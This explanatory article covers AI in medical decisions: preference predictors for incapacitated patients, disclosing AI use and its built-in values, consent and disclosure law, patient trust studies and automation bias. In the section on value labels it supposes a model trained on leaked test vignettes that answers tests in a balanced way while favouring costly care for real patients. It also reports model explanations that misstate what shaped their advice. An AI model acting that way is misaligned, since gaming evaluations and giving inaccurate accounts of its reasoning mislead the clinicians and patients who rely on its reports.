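Many of the surrogates who supported a predictor wanted to decide for themselves how to use its prediction, including whether to follow it. Patients in earlier research also supported predictors, but they disagreed with the surrogates about whose wishes should govern the process. Surrogates also worried that hospitals or insurers might use a predictor to deny expensive care, or that it might be biased against minorities. More than half of those interviewed were African American, and Howard and colleagues note that African Americans report greater suspicion that the health system limits the treatment they can get.

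A prediction could relieve a family or add to the pressure on them. S's husband might be comforted to learn that she would probably have agreed with him. If the prediction matched her parents' view instead, he might feel that he had failed to know his own wife, or that he now had to justify disagreeing with a computer. Earp and colleagues (2026) list damage to relationships among the main objections to the P4, but argue that such concerns call for careful design and regulation rather than abandoning the idea. The interviews can't show how predictions would affect families, because the surrogates were reacting to a description. A trial would have to measure families' distress months later as well as the accuracy of their decisions.

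### Children

Substituted judgement makes little sense for a young child. A baby born at 25 weeks has never had views about intensive care, so there is no earlier choice to reconstruct, and a model trained on adults or on the parents' messages would be predicting what somebody else wants. But a 17-year-old who had lived with cancer for years before losing consciousness might have left clear evidence of what she wanted. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* notes that the guiding principle for adolescents who have capacity is to respect their autonomy, as with adults. For children between these cases, who have real likes and fears but can't yet weigh up a treatment, a prediction could at most inform a judgement about their best interests, for example by suggesting how much they would mind months in hospital. A child who is awake and can talk should be asked first. *AI preference prediction beyond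 substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues for using preference prediction in best-interest decisions more generally.

### Are hospitals using preference predictors?

No hospital appears to be using or piloting a preference predictor for incapacitated patients. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues reported in *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) that none had entered clinical use in the 18 years since the first proposal. The Singapore group is extending its prototype into a proof of concept and hopes it will help people who are growing old alone with no obvious surrogate.

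Ferrario and colleagues blame the way predictors have been designed, rather than the ethical objections or the accuracy of the models. They think designers have treated predictors as high-tech advance directives, which produce a few general preferences and apply them regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved. In their example, intensive care after a severe brain injury, doctors may have to decide about surgery before anyone knows how much the patient will recover, then return to the question as the outlook becomes clearer. S's family had six months to gather her emails and argue about what they meant. A family on the first night after a brain injury would need a prediction that was ready when they arrived. In practice, it would have to be based on questions the patient had answered while well.

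## What should patients and clinicians be told?

If a hospital showed S's family a prediction of what she would want, they would need to know whether it came from her own answers or from those of other young women. Patients who can decide for themselves need the same kind of information about AI advice. A doctor or an AI system could disclose four things:

- that AI contributed to the advice
- whose values the developers built the system to serve
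- what the system assumed about this patient
- which of the patient's preferences would change the advice

Disclosure laws mostly cover whether patients are told that software was involved in a recommendation. That alone does little for a patient choosing between surgery and medication, because it doesn't help her judge whether the software's advice suits her.

In the surgery example, a system that knows nothing about the patient's preferences recommends surgery, which is worth 0.90 to the average patient, over medication, which is worth 0.85. A disclosure covering the last two items could be quite short:

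> The software suggests surgery. It has no information about how much you would mind daily tiredness, so it assumed you would mind about as much as the average patient. If tiredness would hardly affect your life, medication would probably suit you better. It might also suit you better if you would find the lasting complication of surgery much worse than most people do.

Both exceptions come from the calculation. A patient who rates life on the drug above 0.90 should take it. Patients in the example rate the complication at 0.5, but if someone rated it at *c*, surgery would be worth 0.8 + 0.2*c*, which falls below the drug's 0.85 when *c* is under 0.25. A preference can be left out if it could not change the advice, however strongly the patient holds it.

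A language model has no such formula to inspect, and its explanation of what influenced a recommendation may be wrong. In Basu's experiment, the models' explanations nearly always listed the patient's stated preference as an influence, even though their ratings moved little on average. A safer check would be to run the case several times with different preferences and see which ones change the recommendation.

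### A label for a system's values

Patients and clinicians can rarely tell from a single recommendation whose values shaped it. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each procedure recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends physiotherapy and waiting. A doctor could defend either recommendation on medical grounds, so neither would look suspicious.

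Goldberg and her co-authors propose a Values In the Model (VIM) label, like the nutrition label on food. The developer would disclose whether the system was designed to give advice from a particular viewpoint, such as that of a provider trying to maximise its fees. The rest of the label would come from tests of how the system behaves, and could show, for instance, whether it tends towards aggressive or conservative treatment, how it weighs a patient's autonomy against preventing harm, and how much priority it gives to saving resources.

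The label would separate two kinds of values. *Allocative values* concern how money, staff and equipment are shared out, and include the business interests of whoever runs the system. *Individual-care values* concern the trade-offs for one patient, such as quality of life against length of life. The man with back pain might be happy to skip the scan if the advice was meant to spare him an unnecessary test, but not if it was meant to save the insurer money.

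The tests would use a large library of short cases, or vignettes, in which values conflict, such as when a patient prefers a treatment that is unlikely to work. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and policy makers would all answer the cases, and the label would show whose answers the system's choices resemble. For example, a system might usually agree with most insurers and disagree with most patients. Goldberg and colleagues prefer this to training models on more health records, because records reflect payment incentives, time pressure and doctors' incomplete knowledge of what their patients wanted.

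One of their cases shows why a label might be useful. A young woman is in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses nutritional supplements and has not eaten more over the past 24 hours, but her weight has been stable since she was admitted. Her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% prioritized her autonomy and 53% prioritized preventing imminent harm. Answers from 14 language models ranged from forcing treatment to respecting her refusal or watching and waiting, and some mentioned legal liability. Her treatment could therefore depend partly on which model her hospital uses.

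### Problems with labels

One label per model would not be enough. Basu concludes that each specialty would need its own label, because a model's advice can be more aggressive in one than in another. Chandak and colleagues found that priorities can shift between versions of a model, so labels would also need updating with each version. Once a hospital or insurer has added its own instructions, a label based on tests of the original model might not describe the product a doctor uses.

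The vignettes could also end up in the text that developers use to train later models. A model might then give balanced answers to the test cases and still favour expensive treatment for real patients. Goldberg and colleagues suggest replacing the cases regularly and recording what systems recommend in practice, using a proposed logging system called MEDLOG. However, replacing cases makes this year's labels harder to compare with last year's.

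Even a perfectly accurate label describes only how well a model agrees with groups of patients. Suppose that in every vignette 60% of patients choose one option and 40% choose the other. A model that always picked the more popular option could truthfully be labeled as agreeing with the majority in every case, yet 40% of patients would reject its advice. The label should therefore show how divided patients were, and the doctor still has to ask each patient which option they prefer.

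In the feeding-tube case, a model that recommended the tube every time would match the majority of clinicians. A model that recommended it 53% of the time would match the split among clinicians, but it could give opposite advice for two identical patients. Neither pattern would show that the model's advice took into account whether anorexia had impaired this woman's ability to make the decision.

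According to Basu, the group behind the label concluded that no existing organisation has the combination of expertise in AI, medicine and ethics needed to run the tests. The label remains a proposal, and Basu's pilot is a first attempt at filling one in.

### Informed consent

The law on informed consent mainly covers treatments rather than the tools doctors use to choose them. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and faced a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk, partly because she thought most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

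The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is *material* if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternative treatments are reasonable, using their professional judgement, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports it. In the court's example, a doctor who properly narrows ten possible treatments down to four must tell the patient about all four, not just the one the doctor prefers, but need not mention the other six.

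Neither case involved AI, but both matter for doctors who use it. If software shows a doctor only the top-ranked treatment, the doctor still has to work out which other treatments are reasonable and discuss them with the patient. How software narrows the options can also depend on values. If it ranks cancer treatments by survival, a gentler one might fall so far down the list that the doctor never considers it.

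*Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would disclose, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The patient standard makes it easier to argue that doctors must mention AI, since many patients say they care about it, but courts have decided few relevant cases. The law professor Sara Gerke, in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), thinks current consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases, although there are exceptions.

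### Disclosure laws

Knutsson points out in *AI disclosure in healthcare* that no single federal law in the United States requires broad disclosure of AI in healthcare, so a patient's rights depend on the state. Some legislatures have passed separate laws about AI.

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required health facilities and doctors' practices to include a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, and to explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt, so the law covers a chatbot that answers patients on its own but not an AI-drafted reply that a doctor reads and approves before it is sent.

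Texas goes further. Since September 2025, Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's records, to tell patients they are using it and to review the records it creates. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the day they first provide that care. In an emergency they may disclose it later, but must do so as soon as reasonably possible.

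Rhode Island's June 2026 law is much narrower. The whole duty is 43 words long, according to Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island’s new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026). Providers who use AI to document visits must notify patients and check the notes for accuracy. The law therefore requires a doctor to tell a patient about software that writes up her appointment but not about software that helps read her X-ray, even though the X-ray software is much more likely to affect her treatment.

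More state laws are coming, but they may not last. By the end of 2025, 21 states had passed 33 laws on AI in healthcare, according to Mondaq's *The State Of AI Regulation In Healthcare*. That December, a White House executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers a hospital's chatbot but not decision support that a doctor consults in private. Hospitals will later have to tell people when some high-risk systems, such as those for emergency triage, help to make decisions about them. Italy already has a broader rule. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, Article 7 of its Law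 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

None of these disclosure duties requires anyone to tell patients what a system assumed about their preferences. A new California law, AB 1979, may help indirectly. From January 2027, clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can exercise independent judgement when they use AI decision support, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*. Clinicians will find it hard to judge a trade-off independently if the software has already made it without showing them, so clinics would have good reason to ask suppliers for something like a VIM label.

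### What patients want to know

Most people say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,021 American adults in the summer of 2023. Asked whether it was important to be notified about AI in their care, 62.7% answered "very true" and 4.8% "not at all true". Support was stronger among people over 60 than among those under 30. It was also stronger than support for being notified about the use of health information, which an earlier survey had measured on the same scale.

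Agreeing with a survey question takes little effort, however, and nobody in the survey had to read a notice for every piece of software in a hospital. Patients are more selective when researchers let them explain their answers. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants thought it important to hear about every use of AI in their care. But some focus group participants did not mind going without information about appointment scheduling, as long as they heard about AI that played a critical part in diagnosis, surgery or monitoring.

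Other patients see AI as the doctor's business. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about. Another man did want to be told about the AI, so he would know that the opinion was the doctor's own but influenced by it. In Britain, some participants in *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers* felt no need for an explanation because they trusted the National Health Service to have tested any tool it approved.

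That trust is reasonable when the question is whether a tool is accurate, but testing by the health service can't show whether a particular patient would mind being tired every day. The man who doesn't care about his plumber's tools would presumably still want to know if the plumber had assumed he preferred a bath to a shower.

### Does disclosure reduce trust?

Mentioning AI can make people think less of a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. One version did not mention AI, and the others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The doctor's trustworthiness averaged 3.88 out of 5 when AI was not mentioned and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it was. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 without AI, 3.32 with AI for administration,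 and about 3.15 with AI for diagnosis or treatment.

These effects are fairly small, and an advertisement gives people little other information. Someone who has known their doctor for ten years might react less strongly. But another randomised experiment, *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, also found that mentioning AI reduced trust and the intention to seek help. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly refused to use AI. The effect was similar among Republicans and Democrats and across age groups.

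How the doctor uses AI can also affect patients' trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations. In the first of two experiments, with 489 participants, average trust in the decision was lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis as well as highlighting features in an image (5.00 out of 7) than when it only highlighted features (5.37). Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly (5.42 and 5.62).

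In the second experiment, with 570 participants, some doctors formed their own view of the images before looking at the AI's output. In those cases, an AI that suggested a diagnosis no longer lowered trust compared with one that highlighted features. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong AI suggestion could bias the doctor. A doctor who can truthfully say "I looked at your scan first, and then I checked it against the software" may therefore lose less trust than one who only mentions that AI was involved.

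Disclosure may matter less in routine messages. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* reports that telling people about AI did not greatly reduce their satisfaction with a reply. They preferred the shortest disclosure statement, "This message was written by Dr T. with the support of automated tools." That wording somewhat overstates Dr T.'s role in a message that software drafted and Dr T. approved, so patients' satisfaction with a disclosure is a poor measure of how much they learned from it.

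All these experiments tested statements about whether or how AI was used. None told patients what the system had assumed about them, or measured whether disclosure led to treatment that better matched their preferences. Trials that do either may be slow to appear, since the review *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) found only six experimental studies of any kind in the field.

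### Should disclosure be routine?

The case for routine disclosure starts from respect for patients. If many people would think differently about a recommendation because AI influenced it, not telling them takes a decision away from them. Some ethicists call this a form of deceit. In an article quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), the health law scholar Michelle Mello and her colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. They also note that doctors don't usually mention older decision tools, such as software that reads heart tracings, though these also affect treatment.

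In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejects a general duty to disclose. Hatherley argues that hospitals should fix, restrict or stop using a system that is unsafe or biased. Telling patients about the danger would not make the system safer, and it could let hospitals and developers claim that patients had accepted the risk. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* raises a related problem with consent forms, which patients rarely read and often have to sign to get any care.

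This is a strong argument against using disclosure as a substitute for safety, but it is weaker when the system works well and the right choice depends on the patient. No amount of testing would show whether a patient in the surgery example minds tiredness, so disclosure provides something that the hospital can't provide by fixing the system.

Hatherley also doubts that a doctor's use of AI is *material* to a patient's decision. Doctors don't list the lectures, journal articles and previous patients that shaped their advice, and he sees no reason to treat software differently. He doesn't think patients' reactions can settle the matter either. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse care from a gay doctor, but this would not oblige the doctor to disclose their sexuality. He adds that there was no evidence that people distrust clinicians for using algorithms. The experiments by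 Reis and Schaffernak now provide some, but his point about prejudice still stands, because a common reaction may still be unreasonable.

Some reasons for wanting to know are reasonable, though. Doctors can rely too much on a wrong suggestion, as Schaffernak's participants feared. A patient who objects to a system that puts survival ahead of quality of life disagrees with that priority rather than with algorithms in general, and she would object equally to a doctor who shared it.

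Hatherley thinks that the values built into a system pose little threat to patients' autonomy as long as the clinician knows what they are and discusses the options properly. His example is DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses that aim for tight control of blood sugar. This can increase the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which some patients would rather avoid. A doctor who knows the system's aim can adjust the dose, but many doctors don't know what a system prioritises. Rebecca Brendel, a bioethicist at Harvard, told the HMS Center for Bioethics that doctors, patients and health systems are "operating in the dark" about it. Hatherley's argument against a duty to tell patients therefore also supports telling clinicians what a system prioritises.

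He replies that textbooks have values built into them too. They do, but a doctor can read a textbook's reasoning and compare it with other books. With a language model, the doctor may see only a confident recommendation, and thousands of other doctors may be getting the same one.

### What to tell whom

Mello and her colleagues take a middle position on disclosure. They warn that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello uses each tool's risk of harm to decide whether clinicians should ask for permission, simply tell the patient or do neither. Clinicians would need to discuss a system that recommends an operation, but not scheduling software.

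Risk of harm is a sensible test for whether to mention AI, but it does not identify every case where a patient's preferences matter. Treating bacterial meningitis is a very high-risk decision, yet hardly any preference would change an AI system's recommendation to give antibiotics. Choosing between two fairly safe drugs, one with more side effects and one with more blood tests, is low-risk, but the patient's preference could decide the choice. It would therefore be useful to also check whether a preference this patient might plausibly have would change the recommendation. If so, the patient should be told which preference, even if the tool is low-risk.

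Clinicians need more detail than patients. A VIM label would be most useful to clinicians and to the hospital staff who choose systems, because they can use it to compare products and learn which way each one's recommendations tend to lean. When treating an individual patient, clinicians also need to see which preferences the system took from the record, which it assumed, and which would change the advice. They can then check only the important ones with the patient.

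Patients who are told about AI in their care may want to refuse it. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and their health information, but weaker claims over the tools a clinician uses to think. A patient who worries about her records going to an outside company therefore has a better case for refusing than one who objects to any software. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends respecting a refusal when there is a clinically reasonable alternative, without delaying or worsening the patient's care. Such an alternative may not exist once AI is built into the scanner.

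A patient who tells a chatbot about her diagnosis at home already knows that she is talking to AI, so the notice required by Article 50(1) adds little. She is much less likely to know that the chatbot's answer assumes she would mind tiredness as much as the average patient. No doctor is there to tell her, so the answer itself would have to state the assumption, preferably followed by a question about how much tiredness would bother her. If she doesn't reply, that isn't evidence that the assumption was right.

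## When should an AI system recommend, ask or leave the choice open?

A chatbot that doesn't know how much tiredness would bother a patient can recommend one of two treatments based on a guess, and tell her what it guessed. It could also ask her first, or describe both treatments and leave the choice to her. The best response depends on how much a wrong guess would harm her and how readily she and her doctor follow the chatbot's suggestions.

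### Who defers to whom

Deferring means letting someone else's judgement settle a question. An AI system defers to a patient when it tailors its advice to what she says she wants. A clinician defers to the system when they adopt its advice in place of their own judgement. A patient can defer to either the clinician or the system.

Problems can build up when several parties defer at once. If a doctor accepts an AI system's ranking of cancer treatments by survival and the patient accepts the doctor's advice, nobody has asked whether survival matters most to the patient. Deferring to the patient can also go wrong, as when an angina patient asks for PCI because of a false belief.

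Patients may trust AI answers more than they should. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which people could not tell a language model's answers from a doctor's. They rated the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctor's.

Trusting a chatbot can also mean deferring less to the doctor. In a field experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), physicians whose patients had access to a chatbot reported that adherence to their advice was 5.7 percentage points lower. Nobody had told the physicians about the experiment, which makes their reports more believable, although there were only 171 of them. Some patients may have followed bad advice from the chatbot, or some may have realised the doctor's plan didn't suit them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to know what the patients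 wanted. According to MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors*, open disagreement between AI and a doctor can also leave patients less certain, especially those who think machines are more accurate than people.

### Four ways to answer

In a trial of AI advice, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave physicians a case that is useful for comparing the three responses. The trial is reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), and the full text of the case is in the supplement to the *Nature Medicine* version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). A 72-year-old woman with diabetes and poorly controlled high blood pressure has an urgent operation to remove a perforated gallbladder. Four days later, the day before she expects to go home, her heart goes into atrial fibrillation for two hours. She feels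 nothing and the rhythm corrects itself.

An anticoagulant, or blood thinner, such as apixaban would lower her risk of a stroke but make bleeding harder to stop. Suppose that among 100 women like her, a year on the drug would prevent two strokes and cause one serious bleed. (These numbers are invented, and real ones for so short an episode would be much less certain.) If she considers a serious bleed *w* times as bad as a stroke, the drug is better for her when

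2 > *w* × 1,

so she should take it unless she thinks a bleed is more than twice as bad as a stroke. The case description includes nothing about her views.

| Response | What the system might write |
|---|---|
| One recommendation | Start apixaban before you go home. |
| Conditional recommendation | Start apixaban, unless you would find a serious bleed more than twice as bad as a stroke. In that case, go home without it, wear a heart monitor for two weeks and then decide. |
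| Question first | A blood thinner would make a stroke less likely and a serious bleed more likely. Which worries you more, and by how much? |
| Neutral list | You could start a blood thinner now, wear a heart monitor for two weeks and then decide, or do neither. Among 100 women like you, a year on the drug would prevent about two strokes and cause about one serious bleed. |

An AI system should make a single recommendation when hardly any plausible preference would change it. Here, apixaban suits every woman who thinks a stroke is worse than a bleed, and some who think the opposite. But many elderly patients fear a bleed more than their doctors realize, and the evidence could also be wrong. If the drug prevents only half a stroke per 100 women, the tipping point falls from a bleed being twice as bad as a stroke to a bleed being half as bad. A woman who thinks the two are equally bad should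 then go without the drug, so "Start apixaban" would be too confident a recommendation.

A conditional recommendation still favors one option, but it states which preference would reverse the advice. This suits software that only the doctor sees, because the doctor can check the condition with the patient. It gets unwieldy when several preferences matter. Three yes-or-no preferences give eight combinations, and few patients would want to search through eight pieces of advice for the one that applies to them. It also assumes that the patient knows whether she meets the condition, and she may never have thought about how a bleed compares with a stroke.

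Asking first makes more sense for a chatbot, since the patient is there to answer. The chatbot should give her enough facts to understand the question, and should ask it only if her answer could change the advice.

A neutral list of options suits a patient who wants to think for herself, or one who has no settled ranking of them. No list is completely neutral, because the order and wording can influence her. A list can also hide a large difference between the options. If a system put "antibiotics" and "no treatment" side by side for bacterial meningitis, a patient might conclude that doctors consider both reasonable.

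For this woman, a chatbot should ask and then recommend. If only her doctor is using the software, the conditional recommendation is better.

### Stakes, reversibility and urgency

Whether an AI system should ask about preferences depends on how much the patient would lose if it guessed them wrongly. High stakes alone are not a reason to ask. The patient would lose very little from a wrong guess in meningitis, but a lot when the choice is between two operations with different lasting side effects.

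The options can also be so similar that asking her to choose isn't worth her attention. In the trial's scoring guide, apixaban or any of three similar drugs earned full marks as the anticoagulant. A system can name one of them and mention that another needs only one tablet a day, in case that matters to her.

The system has more freedom to recommend a reversible treatment before it knows much about the patient. She can stop taking apixaban at any time, and one physician in the trial proposed starting it and stopping later if home monitoring found no more atrial fibrillation. But a treatment that is easy to stop can still do permanent harm in the first week, for example by causing a serious bleed from a fresh surgical wound.

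Waiting also carries a risk, which the system can estimate. If the two preventable strokes per 100 women are spread evenly over the year, putting off the drug for two weeks while she wears a monitor gives her about a 1 in 1,300 chance of a stroke that the drug would have prevented. Some women, but not all, would accept that risk to avoid a blood thinner so soon after an operation. Waiting overnight so that she can talk to her family carries a risk of about 1 in 18,000, so urgency doesn't justify failing to ask her.

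### Emergencies

Four days earlier, the same woman had arrived with a perforated gallbladder and an infection spreading through her abdomen. The right response then was a single recommendation of antibiotics and an immediate operation. The surgeon still needed her consent if she could understand the decision, but there was no time for a values exercise and little reason to do one.

If she had been unconscious, her doctors should have treated her unless they knew that she had refused such treatment, because treatment usually leaves a patient some later choices and death leaves none. An AI system could help by searching her records for a refusal or an advance directive while the team began treatment. It should not delay treatment because it predicts from her age and religion that she would refuse.

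Patient preferences become relevant again once the immediate danger has passed. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) was a randomised experiment in which critical care physicians chose treatments, with or without AI advice, for written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers judged those choices by simulated health outcomes and also tracked whether physicians chose a treatment that the AI had mentioned or one close to it. Health outcomes are a sensible standard for the first hours, but they are not enough for deciding whether a frail patient should spend a third week on a ventilator, because some people would accept that and others would dread it.

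### Should AI recommend at all?

One position is that AI should inform and never recommend. Any recommendation between reasonable options includes a judgement about how to weigh them, and a widely used model applies the same judgement to thousands of patients. If the software gives only the facts, a person has to weigh the options and may notice that they are making a judgement. This is a serious argument, particularly if doctors defer to software as easily as some experiments suggest.

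However, software that gives only facts leaves the value judgement to someone else, who may not be the patient. Her doctor may simply assume what she wants. A patient alone with a chatbot at home may guess what it seems to favour from the option it describes first. An explicit recommendation with stated assumptions would then be easier to challenge.

*Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies said in October 2026 that describing AI as smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise. They made the statement a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions. But neither medical expertise nor a better model is enough to tell what a particular patient cares about, so someone has to ask her.

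The opposite position is that withholding a recommendation abandons patients who want one. A frightened person who asks "What should I do?" and receives a table of percentages gets less help than a good doctor would give. People who find numbers difficult are likely to be worst affected. This is a strong case for recommending, but not for recommending immediately. A system that knows nothing about the patient can ask a question or two before it recommends an option.

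Others argue that a system should question an ill-informed preference before following it. Suppose the woman refuses apixaban because her sister took warfarin, an older blood thinner, and needed frequent blood tests. Apixaban doesn't require those tests, and the system should tell her so. If she still refuses because she dreads a bleed, she is expressing a value, and the system should stop questioning her refusal. Further questions would pressure her, which is a risk with models trained to persuade patients to accept a target plan.

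People usually apply this rule unfairly. A patient who refuses a recommended drug will probably have to explain why, but nobody checks the reasoning of a patient who accepts it because she wrongly believes it will cure her atrial fibrillation. A system that questions refusals should also check what patients believe when they accept.

### When the patient asks the doctor to decide

Some patients understand the options and still want the doctor to choose. The doctor should respect that preference about who decides, but still needs to ask what matters to them. The woman might say, "You choose. I just don't want to end up like my mother, who couldn't speak after her stroke." That is enough for the doctor to recommend apixaban and ask whether it sounds right to her.

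A conditional recommendation is a poor answer to a patient who has asked her doctor to decide, because it gives the choice back to her. The doctor should work through the conditions and then recommend one option. If she won't discuss her priorities, the doctor can start from what similar patients have wanted, lean towards the option that is easiest to reverse, and remind her that she can change her mind.

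A patient who asks her doctor "What would you do?" is asking for the doctor's judgement. If the doctor reads out the software's recommendation instead, she gets the developer's default values without knowing it. A chatbot asked the same question has no health of its own to protect, so it should say that and ask what she would consider a bad outcome.

### What do doctors do with AI advice?

The trial by Goh and colleagues is one of the few that tested decisions about treatment and further tests rather than diagnosis alone. It randomised 92 American physicians to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to five written cases. A panel of five experts had agreed on a list of reasonable answers for each case, and graders awarded points for these answers without knowing which group the physician was in.

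Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment for variation between physicians and cases. The GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers. Longer answers tended to earn more points, but an advantage of 3.7 points remained when Goh and colleagues adjusted for length. Physicians lost no points for wrong answers. In a separate check, graders thought 4.2% of answers in the GPT-4 group and 2.9% in the other group were highly likely to cause harm, and that 7.7% and 7.5%, respectively, could have caused severe harm.

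An earlier trial of 50 physicians, led by Goh, found no clear benefit for diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a gain of 2 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. The review warns against concluding that models help more with treatment than with diagnosis, since the two trials also differed in their tasks and scoring.

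The treatment trial did not measure whether the advice fitted the patient's preferences. The scoring guide for the atrial fibrillation case has 23 points, including two for recommending an anticoagulant and two for naming the patient's preference or risk tolerance as a factor. A physician could earn all four by writing "Yes, depending on patient preference" without considering what this woman might want. A physician who advised against the drug, imagining that she feared a bleed above everything, would lose the two points for recommending it.

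GPT-4's answer to this case lists the patient's stroke risk, bleeding risk and pattern of episodes, but not her preferences. It gives no firm recommendation, citing only a need for more medical information about her. It also lists mild kidney disease, which the case does not mention.

GPT-4 working alone scored 43.7%, about the same as physicians using it. The cases had no patient to talk to, which removed one of the main things a doctor can add, so the similar scores don't show that physicians add nothing. Goh and colleagues suspect that using the model made physicians pause to consider the patient's circumstances. They also noticed more empathy in those answers, but give no figures. The trial ended in April 2024, and today's models would probably score higher, but the scoring guide would still reward mentioning preferences and provide no way to check whether the plan fits them.

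*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. That is reassuring if both kinds of advice are equally good. But neither the ratings nor the adoption rates measure fit with patient preferences, because adopted advice counts the same whether the patient would have hated it or it suits her. The results also suggest that an "AI-generated" label won't by itself make doctors check whose priorities the advice reflects.

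### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians worked through six cases with AI advice available. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. One suggestion supported the wrong diagnosis by citing a test that the physicians had never seen. The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given only accurate advice. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether training helped.

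Bihorac also covers a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used made little difference. Digital Health Insights reports a similar finding from July 2026, that doctors still tended to trust AI when they had results that contradicted it.

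Experience may offer some protection against bad AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians' accuracy held steady when AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students were more likely to defer to it. One of the researchers explains that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know. Connecticut Public reports that some physicians in the Dartmouth study of draft replies told the researchers they didn't want to use AI because the models made so many errors and overdiagnosed so often.

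All these studies planted or found factual errors. A mistake about values may be harder to catch, because medical knowledge doesn't help detect it. An experienced cardiologist would notice an invented test result, but could read "start apixaban", confirm the stroke risk and dose, and have no way of knowing that the patient would refuse if someone explained the bleeding risk. Experience might even make the mistake harder to catch if the doctor shares the system's assumption about what the patient wants.

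Other results seem to favour more deference to AI. epocrates cites an analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Working together improved the results when the people were better than the model at the task, but worsened them when the model was better. In one comparison of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians using it had a median of 76%. If that pattern holds for newer models, doctors who overrule AI on a diagnosis will often be wrong.

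That doesn't mean doctors should overrule the AI less often about treatment. If a doctor sends the woman home without apixaban because she dreads a bleed, a study that scores accuracy would count this as an error, even though she received the care she wanted. Researchers could record why doctors depart from the advice, then analyse disagreements about medical facts separately from disagreements about what the patient wants.

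### Liability for departing from the advice

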